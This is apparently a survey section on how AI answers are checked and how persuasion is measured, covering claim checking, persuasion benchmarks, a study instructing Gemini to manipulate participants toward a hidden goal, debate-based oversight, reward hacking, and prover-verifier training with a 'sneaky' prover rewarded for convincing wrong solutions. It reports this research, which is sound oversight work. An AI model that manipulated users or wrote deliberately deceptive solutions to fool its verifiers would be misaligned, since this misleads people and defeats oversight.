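Researchers have several ways to find what a text leaves out. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* checked the answers against evidence summaries by medical information scientists, which it treated as complete, and found that the chatbots missed some key information. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compared a news article with other coverage, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also wrote out the missing fact. Comparing coverage works only if another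 outlet has reported the fact.

A model can have the full evidence and still fail to notice that a text is misleading. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether openly available models could tell when a news headline and picture gave a misleading impression of the full article. The models often failed to compare that impression with the article. Training helped, and a small model that learned to contrast the two did at least as well as one almost 30 times its size.

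### Where automated checking fails

A model that checks a text may make the same errors as the model that wrote it. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90% of the claims, although people had found support for only 58%. When it could consult Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65%. ChatGPT overestimated the accuracy of an older model, InstructGPT, by even more, so a general tendency to accept claims probably explains much of the error. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) suggests that models may also be worse at assessing false claims because these are less likely than true ones to appear in the training text.

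Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes, so Hobbs and Hinson use models from three companies. They also count evidence with a shared origin only once. This avoids the problem in Goldman's example of a guru, whose followers' agreement adds no evidence because they believe whatever he says.

A fact-checker may have no agreed answer to check a disputed claim against. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two people and two AI models rated 100 answers about biomedical claims, including many difficult ones, and agreed poorly on every measure. The researchers left the human disagreements unresolved instead of letting an AI model settle them. When a scientific question is open, labeling each claim "true" or "false" would give a misleading impression of certainty. A better report would mark the claim as disputed and describe the evidence on each side.

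The sources may be AI-generated too. Someone checking whether bixonimania was a real disease could have found preprints about it, all of them invented. If one website publishes a chatbot's made-up figure and two others copy it, a checker will find three pages that support the figure. Counting those pages as one source helps only if the checker can tell that they share an origin. Of the citations that Seo and colleagues examined, 29% were to blogs and social media, where anyone can publish AI text. Tracing a figure back to the trial, survey or official record that produced it is safer than counting the pages that repeat it.

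Thorough checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. At that price, checking the 466,769 claims in the political persuasion experiments would have cost about $540,000. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Checking only some of the claims takes less time, and which ones to check depends on the purpose. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how accurate a chatbot is overall, but it could easily miss the one wrong figure in an answer about medicines. Someone about to act on an answer should start with the claims that would change their decision, such as the daily limit for paracetamol.

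## Tests that vary truth and rhetoric separately

A fact-checker can find a wrong figure in an answer but cannot tell how much the wording helped readers to accept it. To measure that, researchers must run an experiment that varies the wording and the facts separately, keeping one the same while changing the other.

### The four-version design

Rome is about one degree of latitude farther north than New York, but many people would guess the opposite because New York has colder winters. Suppose researchers write four short texts about this:

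- *True and plain*: "Rome is farther north. Its latitude is 42 degrees and New York's is 41."
- *False and plain*: "New York is farther north. Its latitude is 41 degrees and Rome's is 39."
- *True and rhetorical*: a warm, confident paragraph that praises the question and compares the true figures step by step.
- *False and rhetorical*: the same paragraph with the false figures and the false answer.

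They give each of 400 readers one text at random. Before and after reading, each person rates from 0 to 100 how sure they are that Rome is farther north. The table uses invented figures to show how many points the average reader moved towards the answer in the text.

| | Plain | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 18 |
| False | 8 | 16 |

effect of truth = [(12 − 8) + (18 − 16)] ÷ 2 = 3

effect of rhetoric = [(18 − 12) + (16 − 8)] ÷ 2 = 7

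interaction = (18 − 16) − (12 − 8) = −2

Rhetoric has a larger effect than truth in this example, and it halves truth's advantage, from 4 points to 2. Researchers who compared only the plain true text with the rhetorical false one would see movements of 12 and 16 points and might conclude that falsehoods persuade better, although the true text did better in both styles.

Random assignment spreads people who know their geography about evenly across the texts. The researchers also need a control group that reads something unrelated, to measure how much people's answers change without the texts. Suppose people become 2 points surer of the right answer just from thinking about the question twice. This adds 2 points to both figures for the true texts and subtracts 2 points from both figures for the false ones, which raises the measured effect of truth by 4 points. Without this change, the effect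 would be −1 instead of 3.

The rhetorical texts must also contain the same facts as the plain ones. If they contained more facts, the experiment would partly measure information density, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be closely tied to persuasion. Some falsehoods are also more plausible than others, so a real study would use dozens of questions rather than one pair of cities.

### Why researchers need to know the answer first

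Researchers need to know the right answer to sort texts into true and false ones, so they cannot run these tests on open scientific questions, unresolved forecasts, or most questions about political values. People often want help with these questions. For forecasts, researchers can store the ratings and score them once the outcome is known.

Mistakes in the answer key also shrink the measured effect of truth. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, movement towards the truth on those questions counts as movement towards falsehood. A real truth effect of 3 points would then appear as about 2.4 (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3).

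Researchers usually pick questions that experts can answer and participants can't, and assume that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer yet. That assumption is hard to test because a false claim in an unsettled field may have no available refutation, unlike a false claim about latitude, which anyone can check in an atlas.

### Scoring the truth advantage

The truth advantage (movement towards true conclusions minus movement towards false ones) can serve as a score for a model under particular instructions. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o scored −1.5 points (12.1 − 13.6) without safeguards and +6.4 points (11.0 − 4.6) when it had to be truthful.

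The truthful instruction weakened GPT-4o's arguments for the theories and also made it less likely to argue for them at all. To separate these effects, the researchers compared only conversations in which GPT-4o would have argued for whichever side they assigned. The truth advantage fell to about 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. So roughly half of the original advantage came from GPT-4o failing to argue for the theories when assigned to do so.

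When ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theory, belief in it still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the highest share of accurate claims. A developer who measured only the accuracy of individual claims would have found little wrong with these conversations.

The score doesn't show how persuasive a model is overall. A model that moves people 2 points in either direction scores zero, the same as one that moves them 30 points in either direction, though the second could do far more harm. Developers should publish both movements along with the difference.

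### Ability and willingness to persuade

Refusals distort other persuasion scores too. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). All nine are automated, and in seven a language model plays the person to be persuaded. The tasks range from talking a simulated person into eating less meat to acting as a con artist who asks for donations.

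Seven different models came first on at least one test. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models. The average over the eight reliable tests was 0.25. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's place typically differs by about five between two tests. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

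Random noise was too small to explain this, but refusals explained some of it. The researchers scored a refusal as zero persuasion, and when they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword.

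Some refusals were harder to spot, as in a test that asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, where GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Its low overall score therefore reflected good behaviour, and someone who got around its safeguards would have a very persuasive tool.

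The tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), partly because most of them rank models by general ability. Scores on the test in which models argue for subjective opinions correlated at 0.90 with a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a single persuasion score indicates how persuasive a model is in the setting tested, but not in general.

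### Manipulative rhetoric without a right answer

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied rhetoric and left truth out. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

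In half the chats, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, it was given the same kind of goal but instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. An AI judge checked the policy chats for eight manipulative techniques and found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the other instructions.

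More manipulation did not reliably change more minds:

- *Policy*: Gemini changed views more than the cards did, but its two sets of instructions did not differ significantly.
- *Finance*: the manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing preferences, but did not significantly increase how many switched sides or how many staked a bonus payment on their choice.
- *Health*: more people switched sides under the manipulative instructions than under the others or after reading the cards.

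Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations within conversations don't show that fear backfired, because Gemini may have used it with people who were already resisting. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than rhetoric, because only one banned invented information.

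Results from India often differed from those in the other two countries, and results on one subject did not reliably predict results on the others. A developer who tested a model only on British voters would learn little about how it affects Indian investors.

The funds and supplements were fictitious, so no choice was right or wrong. Akbulut and colleagues could estimate the effect of manipulative instructions, but not the effect of truth or the interaction between the two. To vary truth as well, they could ask participants which of two real funds had earned more over a past decade, and randomly assign Gemini to argue for the right or the wrong one.

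### Making one model argue both sides

When two writers argue opposite sides, the more convincing one may have the stronger case or may just be the better writer. Having one model argue both sides keeps general skill roughly constant. A reader can do this by asking a chatbot to argue for the opposite of its answer. If the new case is just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the original answer was poor evidence that it was right.

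Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used this approach with four models and 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model every question five times, and again in different words, to find the side it consistently preferred. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge. All four won more often when arguing for the side they preferred.

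Another AI judge compared single arguments without being told which side the model preferred. It reached the opposite verdict, rating arguments *against* a model's preference as clearer and more relevant. These arguments came from the side that lost more often, which also suggests that quality ratings are a poor substitute for measuring persuasion.

The judge may also have picked the winning sides because it already agreed with them. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters and a different order of arguments, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time. If the judge shared the models' usual preferences, the sides they preferred would win whoever argued for them. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether the winning side was right. A model that is consistently wrong about a fact might argue for its mistake just as well.

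### Rewriting an answer in neutral prose

A judge's verdict on an answer should not change if the wording changes but the claims do not. To test this, researchers can have a second model rewrite each answer in neutral prose, with the same facts and reasons but no praise, claims to expertise or expressions of certainty. They then ask the judge about both versions. Suppose a judge assesses 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with these invented results:

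| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 45% | 70% |
| Neutral | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The original wording led this judge to accept 15 more wrong answers and only 5 more right ones than the neutral version did, so the judge does better with the neutral version. If the neutral version had instead lowered both acceptance rates by 10 points, the judge would have become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

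Hwang and colleagues ran this test in reverse by adding rhetoric to wrong mathematical solutions, and AI judges gave the solutions higher scores. In one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, models also rewrite texts to make them more persuasive. To check whether longer rewrites simply scored better, they adjusted for length, and the ranking barely changed. A neutral rewrite needs the same check, because it will usually be shorter than the original.

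The rewriting model may also drop a caveat or correct a mistake, and the judge would then be responding to different content, so someone has to compare the claims in both versions. The method cannot reveal an error that was already stated in neutral prose. The paracetamol answer with the limit of twelve tablets is one example, and a rewrite would leave its dangerous figure as convincing as before.

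### Debate

In *debate*, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Debate rewards truthful models only if exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, an assumption that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sets out.

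In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people answered 88% of the questions correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one. The judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but they made more mistakes when a more capable adviser argued alone for a wrong answer.

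The 28-point gain overstates the value of arguing, because the debaters could quote from a story that the judges could not read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks with no hidden text to quote, such as mathematics, coding and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate's lead over a single adviser was smaller on these tasks, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

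Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate works. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic, in which the strong model defended its own solution.

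In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score is the average of F1 for right solutions and F1 for wrong ones. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the three successful pairs, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. If the critic gave an input that would break a program, for example, the judge worked through that input. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised the critic's claims.

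Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second independent defender could not replace the critic. Someone who wants to check a chatbot's answer could therefore ask another model for one critique and then test its objections. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their two conditions as a hypothesis. They have not tested it on subjects such as research plans, where no program can verify the answer.

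### Debates with human judges

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known science and technology. A typical question was whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each, and neither had a hidden text to quote from.

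The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the group that saw a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because people who started at 41.3% would have gained almost 9 points by guessing at random between the two options.

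Pooling people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight given to confident ones, improved accuracy, and the group decision was right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those that people rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence.

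The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges that started without any assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% without reading either side to 90.4% after reading both. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

### When the wrong side wins a debate

When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the model that spoke second in nearly every pairing, because the other model had no chance to answer its last argument. The researchers avoided this in 2026 by having both sides write at the same time.

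Some views are easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are true. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this among the limitations of its debates. A false answer with one vivid example may beat a true answer that needs a page of statistics. The debaters can also share a mistake, in which case neither will point it out.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, told some of them to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones, and let them discuss the debate. Discussion made panels of different models more accurate, but not panels of copies of the same model. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. On mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time.

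Developers can also use debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In the mathematics experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), this led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. But accuracy levelled off below what training on known answers could achieve. The researchers expect that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

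### Training a checker against a deliberate deceiver

*Prover-verifier training* also uses two opposing writers, but their purpose is to train the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, developed a version for school mathematics at OpenAI. A large model (the *prover*) writes solutions, and a much smaller one (the *verifier*) estimates whether they are right. Training alternates between the two:

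1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

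The ideal result has two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even those written by a similar model trained to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to a simplified version of the game has both properties, though real models only approximate them.

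The verifiers became harder to fool. After each round, the researchers attacked them with freshly trained provers, including one rewarded only for being convincing. Such provers can end up producing mostly wrong solutions that the verifier still accepts. Verifiers initially trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. For verifiers initially trained with ten times as much, no attack succeeded after the initial round within the training time allowed.

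The method also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge with each round. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and were correct much more often.

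The sneaky prover also improved during training. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, but later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the wording of the problem. The contractors caught fewer of these flaws as training went on, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design problems. A trained verifier may therefore get better at catching deception while people with little time get worse at it.

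A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, perhaps because it could not follow the solutions at all. One as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Training for readable solutions reduced accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, the helpful prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

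Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their tests, the solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover trained in roughly the older way answered 22.3% correctly.

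The translated solutions keep the solver's answers, including the wrong ones, so 43% of them were wrong and the verifier still has to catch those. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

A trained verifier reads only the problem and the solution, so it still judges from the text alone. It has an advantage because it was trained on many right and wrong solutions from the same kind of writer, along with the correct answers. This training works well in mathematics, where the steps are written out, but it would help much less with a question such as when the last ferry leaves an island. A sneaky prover could write "17:55" or "18:40" in the same sentence, and the verifier would find no flaw in either without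 the timetable.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it uses beyond the text | What it separates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Outside sources | True claims from false ones | Misses omissions and false conclusions drawn from true claims |
| Four-version experiment | Known answers and randomly assigned readers | The effect of truth from the effect of rhetoric | Cannot cover open questions; a change of style may also change the content |
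| Truth-advantage score | Known answers and beliefs before and after | Movement towards truth from movement towards falsehood | Mixes ability with willingness; hides how large both movements are |
| Automated persuasion tests | A simulated listener or an AI scorer | More persuasive models from less persuasive ones, on one task | Rankings change with the task; a refusal looks like weakness |
| Manipulation tests with people | A control group and choices with money at stake | How often a model manipulates from how well it works | Cannot measure accuracy when no choice is right or wrong |
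| Arguing both sides | The same model's case for the opposite answer | The strength of a case from the skill of its writer | The judge may already favour one side; the model may refuse the other |
| Neutral rewriting | A second version with the same claims | A judge's response to wording from its response to content | The rewrite may alter the claims; plainly worded errors survive |
| Debate | An opponent's objections and sometimes hidden evidence | Answers that withstand objections from answers that do not | The critic knows no more than the judge, or the judge does not check the objections |
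| Prover-verifier training | Known answers during training | Right solutions from convincing wrong ones | New kinds of deception; subjects where the evidence is not in the text |
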